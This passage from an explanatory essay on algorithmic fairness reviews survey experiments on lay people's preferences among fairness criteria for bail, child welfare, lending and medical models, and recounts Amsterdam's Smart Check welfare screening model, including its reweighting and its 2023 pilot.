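| Equal error rates among people not flagged | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0% |
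| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

Demographic parity was easily the most popular criterion wherever it was an option. In the crime scenario, it matched the choices of 78% of women and 79% of men, and of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, although liberals made up about three-quarters of the sample. A typical reason from participants who favored it was that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which doesn't take into account whether they did reoffend.

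### Why demographic parity may have won

Srivastava and colleagues used only pairs with the same overall accuracy, so that accuracy couldn't influence the choice. Participants therefore never had to weigh the extra mistakes that demographic parity causes when base rates differ.

Demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to check. Participants can check the first two rows of the invented example by counting flags. To check the next two, they have to pick out the people who reoffended, count the ones the algorithm missed, and compare the groups, for two algorithms at once. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this difference in difficulty may explain part of the result.

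In a smaller test that bears on this suspicion, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people a version of the screen that calculated the disparities for them and asked them to pick the relevant one from a menu. Demographic parity matched the choices of 17 participants for crime but only 9 for skin cancer. The paper describes this as a majority in both scenarios, but 9 of 20 is not a majority. Doing the arithmetic for people made no difference to the result for crime, so the arithmetic can't explain that result, but it may well explain some of the result for cancer. The sample is too small to conclude more.

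The choice of which criteria to compare matters too. The main experiment left out equal FPRs, the criterion behind half of ProPublica's complaint. A later run added equal FPRs but dropped demographic parity, and in the crime scenario equal FPRs matched more people than any other criterion. Srivastava and colleagues take the large share of unmatched people in that run as further evidence for demographic parity, since many participants seemed lost without it. That is plausible, but the experiments never compared the two criteria directly, so nobody knows how many of the 80% would have preferred equal FPRs.

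### When equality has a cost

In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues did make people choose between accuracy and equality by asking which of three algorithms was the most morally desirable.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| Intermediate | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% |

People gave more weight to accuracy when mistakes were serious, such as a missed skin cancer or an undeserved year in prison, than when the algorithm predicted flu symptoms or set a $2,000 bail. The equal algorithm was worse for both women and men than the most accurate one, so anyone who chose it was willing to make both sexes worse off for the sake of equality. However, the scenarios differed in more than their stakes. For example, the bail algorithm predicted whether defendants would miss a court date, while the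 sentencing algorithm predicted crime.

Harrison and colleagues told 502 Mechanical Turk workers that a city was considering a model to decide who should get bail, based on whether a defendant would turn up for trial. Each participant compared two models. One model treated Black and white defendants equally on one property but unequally on another, and the other did the reverse.

| Property | Equal version | Unequal version |
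|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% for both races | 79% and 53% |
| Share granted bail | 53% for both races | 65% and 41% |
| Mistakenly denied bail (FPR) | 35% for both races | 45% and 24% |
| Race | Model ignores it | Model uses it |

Some of these figures come from ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, and Harrison and colleagues invented the rest. Four properties give six pairs, and either race could be the disadvantaged one, so the experiment had 12 versions with about 42 people in each.

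The clearest preference was for equal FPRs over equal accuracy. When the unequal figures disadvantaged white defendants, 53.7% of participants probably or definitely preferred the model with equal FPRs, and 14.6% the one with equal accuracy. When they disadvantaged Black defendants, 56.8% preferred equal FPRs and 18.2% equal accuracy. Participants also preferred equal FPRs to equal shares granted bail (demographic parity), by 47.4% to 15.8%, but only when white defendants were disadvantaged. Participants had no statistically significant preference in the other nine versions, and at least 24% favored each model.

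Harrison and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the anger about COMPAS, which they describe as equalizing accuracy at the expense of FPRs. But Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds of predictive parity, not equal accuracy. Equal accuracy and equal FPRs are also mathematically compatible. With Broward County's base rates, a tool could classify about 65% of defendants correctly in both racial groups and have an FPR of 32% in both, provided that its FNR was 38% for Black defendants and 40% for white ones. Its PPV would then be 67% for Black defendants and 55% for white ones. The participants therefore chose between two compatible criteria and were not asked to choose between predictive parity and equal error rates, which do conflict when base rates differ.

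Participants may also have misread the FPR. The survey described it as the percentage of defendants mistakenly denied bail, without adding that it was a percentage of those who would have turned up. Read literally, that description makes the numbers impossible, because a model that is right about 79% of a group can't wrongly deny bail to 35% of it. Participants who didn't notice this would have overestimated how common the mistakes were, which could have made the FPR seem more important.

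Many participants preferred a human judge to either model, and this preference was significant in 8 of the 12 versions. Among people comparing equal FPRs with equal accuracy, 80.5% preferred a judge when white defendants were disadvantaged and 65.9% when Black defendants were. Their most common reason was that a judge can consider each case individually.

### Interviews about child welfare

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock, Chouldechova and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight people from social work programmes, five of whom had experience as social workers. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and concerned a tool like the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child abuse hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The participants explored artificial data modelled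 on the county's records.

The interviewers asked about five traits: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the gender of the alleged perpetrator. For each trait, participants said whether a fair algorithm should ignore the trait, whether it should flag equal shares of each group (demographic parity), and whether it should have equal error rates across groups. Eight of the twelve participants supported equal error rates, and all eight did so for every trait. Participants supported demographic parity in 43% of their answers and ignoring the trait in 42%. With only twelve people, a lead of this size is weak evidence about social workers or parents in general. Participants could also approve of all three criteria, so they never had to rank them.

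Seven participants wanted demographic parity for boys and girls and six wanted it across races, but only three wanted it across ages. Several expected younger children to be at higher risk, in one case because small children can't yet tell anyone what is happening. These participants had arrived on their own at the standard objection to demographic parity, which is that groups can differ in actual risk.

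They also disliked the usual way of equalizing error rates, which is to lower accuracy for one group. One participant rejected the criterion for that reason, explaining, "I wouldn't want to lower the accuracy of a group." Another supported equal error rates for every trait but didn't think anyone should lower accuracy to get them, while a third was willing to accept lower accuracy. Some of the support for equal error rates was therefore support for better predictions.

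### Dividing a loan between two people

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people to judge decisions about individuals. In their scenario, a loan officer has to divide $50,000 between two people who have each applied for $50,000 to start a business and who differ only in how reliably they repay loans. Participants rated three decisions from 1 ("not fair at all") to 9 ("completely fair"): giving everything to the more reliable applicant, giving each of them half, and splitting the money in proportion to their repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives them about $31,800 and $18,200.

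In the first study, 200 Mechanical Turk workers each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one for all four pairs. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to one person when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%. For the two widest gaps, 90% against 10% and 100% against 20%, their ratings of the proportional split and of giving everything to one person did not clearly differ.

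In a second study, 1,800 other people learned that one applicant was Black and the other white. They now considered the proportional split fairer than giving everything to one person for every pair of rates. They also considered it fairer than the equal split, except at 55% and 50%, where the two splits are almost the same. For the two widest gaps, participants considered giving everything to the stronger applicant fairer than splitting the money equally, but only if the stronger applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

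The preference for proportional division seems fairly robust. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021), a review of 39 studies, reports that another team used the same scenarios and got the same result. Its implications for the fairness criteria are less clear, partly because the proportional rule has a confusing name. Saxena and colleagues call it "calibrated fairness", and Srivastava and colleagues describe it as similar in essence to calibration. But calibration within groups is about whether scores are correct, and a lender with perfectly calibrated scores could still divide the money in any way. Saxena and colleagues' study therefore doesn't support Northpointe or Hedden.

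Proportional division is also impossible in most disputes about algorithms, because decisions such as whether to release a defendant can't be split. The rule could be changed to a lottery that gives the more reliable applicant a better chance of the whole loan, and the idea behind the rule does use probabilities. But the participants didn't rate that option, and people who like a generous compromise may not like leaving the decision to chance.

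### Why the answers differ

Starke and colleagues find that people's fairness preferences depend heavily on context. But the experiments on bail, loans and child welfare also used different methods, so it is hard to tell whether the domain or the method explains their different results. When Srivastava and colleagues changed the domain and kept the method fixed, demographic parity came out ahead both times. The domain also can't explain why the results from their crime scenario disagreed with those from Harrison's bail scenario, since both concerned criminal justice and used workers from the same website.

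The studies also asked different questions. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues asked, among other things, which one people would choose. Harrison's data suggest that this difference matters, because a person can call one algorithm more discriminatory and still prefer it. In that experiment, 39% of participants rated at least one model as both at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. One of them thought that a model was unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of both races, but added that this "still seems like a high error rate".

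Cheng and colleagues found that participants interpreted the question "should a fair algorithm flag equal shares?" in different ways. Some took it to ask whether equal shares were enough for fairness. Others took it to ask whether they were necessary, or whether somebody should force the algorithm to produce them. Two participants rejected both demographic parity and equal error rates throughout because they were thinking of forced equality. They might have accepted either criterion if the equality had arisen without intervention. The wording also favored equal error rates, because that question asked whether predictions should be "equally accurate", which is hard to oppose.

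Studies in this field measure fairness inconsistently. Of the 39 that Starke and colleagues reviewed, seven used a single question, sixteen adapted scales designed for decisions by people, and three inferred fairness from which algorithm participants preferred. No validated scale for algorithms existed. At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States, so even consistent results might not apply elsewhere.

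The experiments also limited which criteria people could choose. None of the four offered calibration, which Hedden defends, and only Srivastava and colleagues tested predictive parity. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants could pick a separate measure for each feature, such as gender or credit history. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a person would have got the same decision if the feature had been different. They chose a rule of their own 28 times, equal opportunity 20 times and equalized odds only 10 times. One participant used four different measures for four features, so even one person may not have a single criterion of fairness.

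The way researchers present the numbers affects which model people choose. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023), participants chose a fair model over a biased one 49.8% of the time when they read text descriptions, but 34.8% of the time when they saw bar charts. Harrison and colleagues used bar charts labelled with percentages, whereas Srivastava and colleagues mainly used coloured figures that participants had to count themselves. A difference of 15 percentage points would be enough to reverse many of the narrower results in Harrison's experiment.

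Finally, people may not understand what they are choosing. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one of four hiring rules, with pictures, and tested them on it. One question was whether the rule always allowed a manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 53%. Most of the questions in the original test were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so guessing would have earned nearly half the marks. People's confidence that they understood the rule was unrelated to their score.

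People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school. The rule requiring equal false negative rates was the hardest, with scores 11 points below those for demographic parity, although Saha and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions about it because the answers were too inconsistent. A positive decision in this study meant a job offer, so the rule was about qualified people who didn't get one. Several participants were confused about why an employer would turn down qualified people at all. Participants might have done better with the equivalent wording "qualified men and women should have the same chance of an offer", which is what Hardt and colleagues meant by equal opportunity.

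People who understood a rule better tended to like it less. In an earlier study of 147 people, who all read about demographic parity, those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers out of 9, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. This suggests that some of the support for demographic parity comes from people who haven't noticed its drawbacks. But in the larger study, which covered all four rules, the correlation between understanding a rule and disliking it was only about 0.11, far too weak to explain a result like Srivastava's 80%. Starke and colleagues also suspect that demographic parity is popular because the alternatives are too complex for a lay audience, and they advise against designing systems by popular opinion alone.

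Another gap is that none of the four main experiments explained to participants why the groups differed. Some of Cheng's participants supplied their own explanations. One pointed out that older children have more adults watching them at school, so more people report their cases, which doesn't mean that older children suffer more abuse. Later studies, such as *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), which deals with infra-marginality, look at how differences between groups affect people's judgements.

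## How beliefs about causes change fairness judgements

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* reports an experiment in which giving people some information about how two groups differed, and what might explain the difference, changed which model they considered fairest. Surveys about bail similarly suggest that people who disagree about fairness often disagree about causes, such as whether a poor record reflects someone's choices or their circumstances.

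### When a gap in accuracy seems fair

The experiment described a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of two unnamed races, A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and the hospital had three times as much training data for Race A. Participants rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

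- **Equal at the higher level:** 88% accuracy for both races.
- **Equal at the average:** 83% for both.
- **Unequal:** 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

All 85 participants answered 28 such questions, which combined seven versions of the accuracy figures with four versions of the amount of data.

| What participants knew about the separate models | Average fairness ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Equal at the higher level was significantly above the other two |
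| Both were equally accurate | Both equal systems were above the unequal one |
| One was 10 points more accurate | Unequal was highest, and significantly above equal at the average |

People therefore favoured equal accuracy until they learned that the groups differed, and then tended to favour keeping the difference. The amount of data also mattered. When Race A had more data but lower accuracy, participants rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When Race A had more data and higher accuracy, the unequal system still had the highest average rating, but not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers suggest that a group with plenty of data and poor results seems harder to diagnose, whereas one with little data and poor results may just need more data. Participants seem to have reasoned much like the philosophers who use infra-marginality to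 excuse unequal error rates.

Oddly, the system with 88% accuracy for both races usually got a lower average rating than the unequal system, even though it is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. The researchers suggest that participants treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and disliked departures from it. Participants may also have doubted that any system could gain ten points for Race B. The differences in ratings between these two systems were mostly not statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that people would refuse a real improvement. The comparison with the system that has 83% accuracy for both races is more informative, because that system raises accuracy for Race B by five points and lowers it for Race A by the same amount.

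The researchers showed participants accuracy instead of base rates because they expected base rates to confuse people, but neither can substitute for the other. If 5% of Race A and 15% of Race B had cancer, a model that never predicted cancer would miss every case but still be 95% accurate for Race A and 85% accurate for Race B, the same figures as in one version of the question. The survey also said that a system "accurately identifies cancer" a certain percentage of the time, which many people would take to mean the share of cancers it finds. We can't tell whether participants were accepting a gap in overall accuracy or a much more serious gap in missed cancers.

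The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. People who know that models do badly when data are scarce may draw conclusions from the amount of data where most patients would not. In addition, of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as answering too quickly or inconsistently.

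### Which inputs people think a court may use

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, told a broader sample of 576 Americans that judges in Broward County used a computer program to help decide who gets bail. They then asked whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. The figures below come from the 196 participants from Mechanical Turk. The other 380, who resembled the US population more closely, ranked the ten kinds of information similarly but agreed with each other less.

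| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
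| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Northpointe says that COMPAS does not use most of the questionnaire to predict risk, so these answers do not establish whether people consider its risk score fair. But participants objected to the use of particular inputs, which the statistical criteria do not assess. None of the ten inputs is race or sex. A tool could have equal error rates across races and still rely on school grades, which most participants considered unfair.

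To find out why people disagreed, the researchers asked them to rate each input on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, whether courts could assess it reliably, whether a person could change it by choice, and whether it could cause someone to breach bail. Others concerned privacy, vicious cycles, and links with race or other protected traits. A single formula used these ratings to predict whether a person would call an input fair. It correctly predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk answers, compared with 57% for predicting "fair" every time.

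People who saw an input in the same way therefore tended to agree on whether it was fair to use. Participants disagreed about the inputs' properties, especially the causal ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (answers spread evenly over all seven options) to 1 (everybody gives the same answer). Agreement was below 0.2 for every input on whether protected traits such as race influence it, and on whether using it would harm protected groups. The researchers conclude that people mostly reason about fairness in the same way but start from different beliefs about the facts.

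That conclusion is probably too strong. Relevance was by far the best predictor, with each extra point on the seven-point scale multiplying the odds of a "fair" answer by 2.47. Causal beliefs had a smaller effect of their own, with a multiplier of 1.29 for the belief that an input could cause a breach of bail. But judgements of relevance can be partly moral. Someone who thinks it wrong to detain people over their school grades may call the grades irrelevant for that very reason, in which case the formula partly uses a moral judgement to predict that same judgement.

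*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 329 people and found that conservatives considered most inputs fairer than liberals did. The political extremes differed by about one point out of seven, but all political groups ranked the inputs in much the same order. The researchers point out that American conservatives tend to explain crime by individual choices and liberals by social conditions, so the difference may be another disagreement about causes. That is a guess, because the survey didn't ask participants how they explain crime.

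### Favouring a disadvantaged group

The statistical criteria aim at some kind of equality, but some scholars want algorithms to favour groups that have suffered discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview and 595 about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Each person read one of four descriptions:

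- An affirmative algorithm favours members of historically marginalized groups over similar people from other groups.
- A discriminatory algorithm favours members of historically privileged groups.
- A fair algorithm is equally likely to recommend similar people whatever their group.
- The fourth description said nothing about groups.

The descriptions didn't name any group or use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory". "Fair" here is closer to individual fairness than to any criterion that compares groups.

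The fair algorithm got the best ratings in both settings. In hiring, people preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one, but for bail they rated the two about equally badly. The more liberal people were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm in hiring. For bail, opinions divided by race, with White participants considering the affirmative algorithm less fair than other participants did. Gender made no significant difference in either setting.

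These divisions were small compared with the overall effect of which algorithm people read about, which accounted for about 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. That effect also varied with politics in hiring and with race in bail, but these differences accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalized. When they asked participants to name marginalized groups, 82% mentioned racial groups, 23% mentioned women or men, and 16% mentioned people on low incomes. Liberals were more likely to name several of these groups, and in the bail study White participants were less likely to name racial minorities. The evidence is indirect, but people who don't think a group is disadvantaged plausibly see no reason to favour it.

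Some participants first read two paragraphs explaining that certain groups had suffered discrimination in hiring or bail decisions and still did. Reading them had no significant effect on how participants rated any of the algorithms.

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers asked Americans whether a tool that predicts the risk posed by defendants should take race into account. Of those given no background information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race. Others first read an argument that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go. Three earlier arrests would then indicate less danger in a Black man than in a white man, and a tool that ignored race would overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants. People who read this had, on average, no clear preference between the tools. Each group had only about 60 people, but the researchers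 found similar shifts among computer scientists and lawyers.

Other participants saw only what share of Black and white defendants each tool would release. The tool that ignored race released half of each group, while the other released, for example, 70% of Black defendants and 30% of white ones. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released, but it stayed lower than among people who had read the argument about arrests. The researchers suspect that the argument was easier to relate to. It also gave people a reason to think that the tool that ignored race was wrong, and many who chose the tool that used race said it would predict better.

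This may be why the paragraphs about injustice failed. They said that some groups had suffered discrimination, but not that a neutral algorithm would misjudge anyone. The affirmative algorithm chose between people with similar qualifications or criminal records, so favouring one of them may have looked like showing a preference rather than correcting an error. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, people care less about whether a group has suffered injustice than about whether the injustice has distorted the evidence.

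### A parole experiment on explaining bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such information changes what people do as well as what they think. In the study, 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes, so that every group had the same records and the same base rate.

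Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was, against which race, and which inputs contributed most to the bias. The researchers generated the charts from random numbers and made the recommendations correct half the time, so neither helped anyone predict better.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group came out ahead. The last row of the table, calculated separately, is the average gap that an unbiased person would produce by chance.

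| | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap expected by chance, with no bias | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, and chance gaps between groups shrink as the number of decisions grows. Suppose someone judges four Black and four white candidates and has a 60% chance of being right about each, which is roughly how accurate participants were. Getting three right in one group and two in the other makes a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates of each race, chance tends to produce smaller gaps. The observed gaps are no larger than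 an unbiased person would produce, and they shrink at about the same rate.

The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but this arithmetic suggests that the difference could account for the whole effect on accuracy gaps. The gaps in false positive rates between the races fell from 40 to 17 points, but they have the same problem and depend on even fewer cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that explaining bias makes people fairer. Participants also found the system with the chart significantly harder to use. A better test would give people the same number of decisions with and without the chart.

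### Should the public choose the criterion?

The theorems don't determine which criterion to use, and philosophers disagree, so one could let the public decide. People subject to a bail or benefits system have a claim to a say in how it treats them, and the company that builds a risk score has no special authority on whether a needless detention is worse than a missed crime. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* adds the practical argument that people may stop trusting a system if they consider its corrections unfair.

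Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest using data, rather than the public's guesses, to establish causes, such as whether an unstable job makes people more likely to breach bail. They would then apply the moral reasoning that most people share, as learned from surveys, to decide whether a court may use information about a defendant's job. They don't claim that this shared reasoning is "objectively true", and they expect it to vary between societies.

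A majority may accept unfair treatment of a minority, though. Two-thirds of the people surveyed by Lima and colleagues were White, so an average of all the answers on bail gives White participants' views twice the weight of everyone else's combined, although racial minorities have more at stake. The surveys contain little sign that people want open discrimination, since liberals and conservatives both condemned the algorithm that favoured privileged groups. The greater danger is that people will accept a disparity because they wrongly believe it is natural. If the hospital's system did worse for Race B only because nobody had collected enough data, and the majority accepted the difference as natural, doctors would continue to miss cancers in patients of that race.

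Democracies usually deal with this problem by limiting what a majority may decide, and discrimination law already sets some limits. The public could then choose among the criteria the law permits. This helps, but it doesn't settle cases where people disagree about whether a criterion violates anyone's rights.

Public opinion also depends on how the question is asked. Nyarko and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 100 people in which 21% thought it was fair to use race to assess defendants' risk, but 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate.

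However, people can change their minds without being manipulated. An answer that changes because a bar chart has replaced a sentence probably means little, but people who change theirs after learning that arrests are a misleading measure of danger have responded to a relevant reason. Defenders of public choice can therefore argue for consulting people after they have heard the arguments. In this survey, the passage about arrests gave only one side, and nobody read opposing arguments before answering, such as the argument that using race means judging a Black defendant by what other Black defendants have done. People also had little time to think, since the survey took about ten minutes. A fairer test would present both sides, let people question experts and each other, and check whether their views settled.

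Even a settled and well-informed opinion doesn't make a criterion fair. If most people think a ten-point gap in accuracy is acceptable, they could still be wrong. A public decision does seem able to give an institution the authority to use a criterion without proving it correct, just as an election can settle a tax rate without proving it just. But a survey of paid volunteers doesn't have this authority, because an election gets it from everybody being able to vote and to reverse the result later.

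A better reply is to use people's reasons instead of their judgements. The cancer experiment suggests that many people would accept a gap if one group were harder to diagnose, but would be less sure if the hospital had collected too little data. A hospital can investigate which is true by collecting more data on the worse-served group and checking whether the gap closes. This is harder in criminal justice, where arrest records alone can't show how many people reoffended without getting caught.

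Another proposal is to give more weight to the views of the people affected. In the survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile records 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair than others did. Fewer than 50 participants had attended one, and the researchers didn't ask in what role. But they reasonably argue that the bodies overseeing such algorithms should include people with this experience. Those people may know things that lawyers and programmers don't, such as how a juvenile record comes about.

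People affected by a decision may also judge it in their own interest, and they may disagree with one another. Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, found that parents on the whole considered algorithms a fairer way to allocate school resources than traditional methods, but their views were sharply divided. Bail decisions affect defendants, their families and possible future victims, who want protection from different mistakes. Consulting all of them can reveal facts and objections that the designers missed, but a court must still decide how to weigh a needless detention against a preventable crime.

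## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam's city government had to choose a fairness criterion when it built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Officials consulted welfare recipients and adjusted the model when it failed the fairness test. They tried it on real applications in 2023 and abandoned it the same year.

The model is unusually well documented because the city gave the model's code and internal documents to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual applicants' data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, some of which differed slightly from the city's own earlier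 report.

### What the model learned from

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that the city could investigate fewer people and be right more often. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

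Officials knew the risks. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after a scandal in which authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that let staff trace scores to particular inputs. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third decided on the application.

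Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model at least partly imitated the staff's judgements and could learn any prejudice in them.

The past cases were also a poor sample of applicants. More than half had a positive label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A cut-off that works on such data can flag far too many ordinary applicants. For Dutch applicants, the first version flagged 44% of those with a positive label and 26% of the others. If only 7% of applicants deserved an investigation, a model with the same rates would flag 27% of all applicants, and about eight in nine of those flags would be wrong. The real figures would differ, because ordinary applicants are unlike people who have already aroused suspicion.

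### Who the first model disadvantaged

Lighthouse published these results for the first version of the model, before the city tried to correct it. The last column shows which group has more reason to complain by each measure.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
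| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with a negative label (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

We can calculate the base rates from the last two rows. Wrongly flagged people were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of Dutch applicants with a negative label, so 13.70/25.86 = 53% of Dutch applicants had a negative label. For non-Dutch applicants, the share was 17.68/43.88 = 40%. The base rates were therefore about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

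As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate, here non-Dutch applicants, had the higher FPR, but flags for that group were more often correct. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants. The disparity was smaller when wrongful flags were measured as a share of all applicants in each group. By that measure, they were only 1.3 times as common among non-Dutch applicants.

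The false negative rate (FNR) was about 56% for Dutch applicants and 41% for the others, so Dutch applicants with a problem in their paperwork were more likely to escape investigation. Whether escaping investigation is an advantage depends on the consequences of a missed mistake. The city argued that catching mistakes early protects people from having to repay benefits later.

### The criterion the city chose

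Amsterdam aimed to equalize the measure in the last row, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) tells developers to work out who a system might harm, and how, before choosing a measure. For Smart Check, the city considered needless investigations the main harm and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the measure in the second row, which is predictive parity stated in terms of errors, because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

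The false positive share is easier to calculate than the FPR because the city needs to know only how many people are in each group and how many flags turned out to be wrong. For the FPR, the city would also have to know how many of the people it never investigated had a correct application.

But even when the false positive share is equal, applicants with nothing wrong in their applications can be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Suppose the city wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group. With the base rates above, the FPR would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing wrong in their applications. If the higher base rate came partly from prejudiced labels, the false positive share would also miss the wrongful flags that those labels record as correct.

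### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first version on recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The team responded by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and to non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to everyone else. In an invented example with 100 people in each group, of whom 50 Western and 60 non-Western people have a positive label, these weights would equalize the base rates:

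| | Weight, positive label | Weight, negative label | Base rate before | Base rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 1.10 | 0.90 | 50% | 55% |
| Non-Western | 0.92 | 1.13 | 60% | 55% |

A model trained on the weighted data relies less on any input that predicted trouble mainly because it was common among non-Western applicants. The city uses nationality only in training, whereas separate cut-offs would require it to know each new applicant's nationality when making a decision.

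On the older applications, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the share of flags that were wrong came to differ substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap, which the city had not checked for, also grew.

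Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model balanced by nationality might still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unfairly, and that such unfairness is harder to detect in smaller groups. He also thought the project was misguided regardless of its statistics, because it judged people by the past behaviour of others.

### The pilot in 2023

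From the spring of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The bias had reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse found that the model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and barely changed the chance of finding a problem. The journalists think the cut-off was too low for a population with far fewer positive labels than the training data, and that raising it could have fixed this. They found the reversed bias harder to explain.

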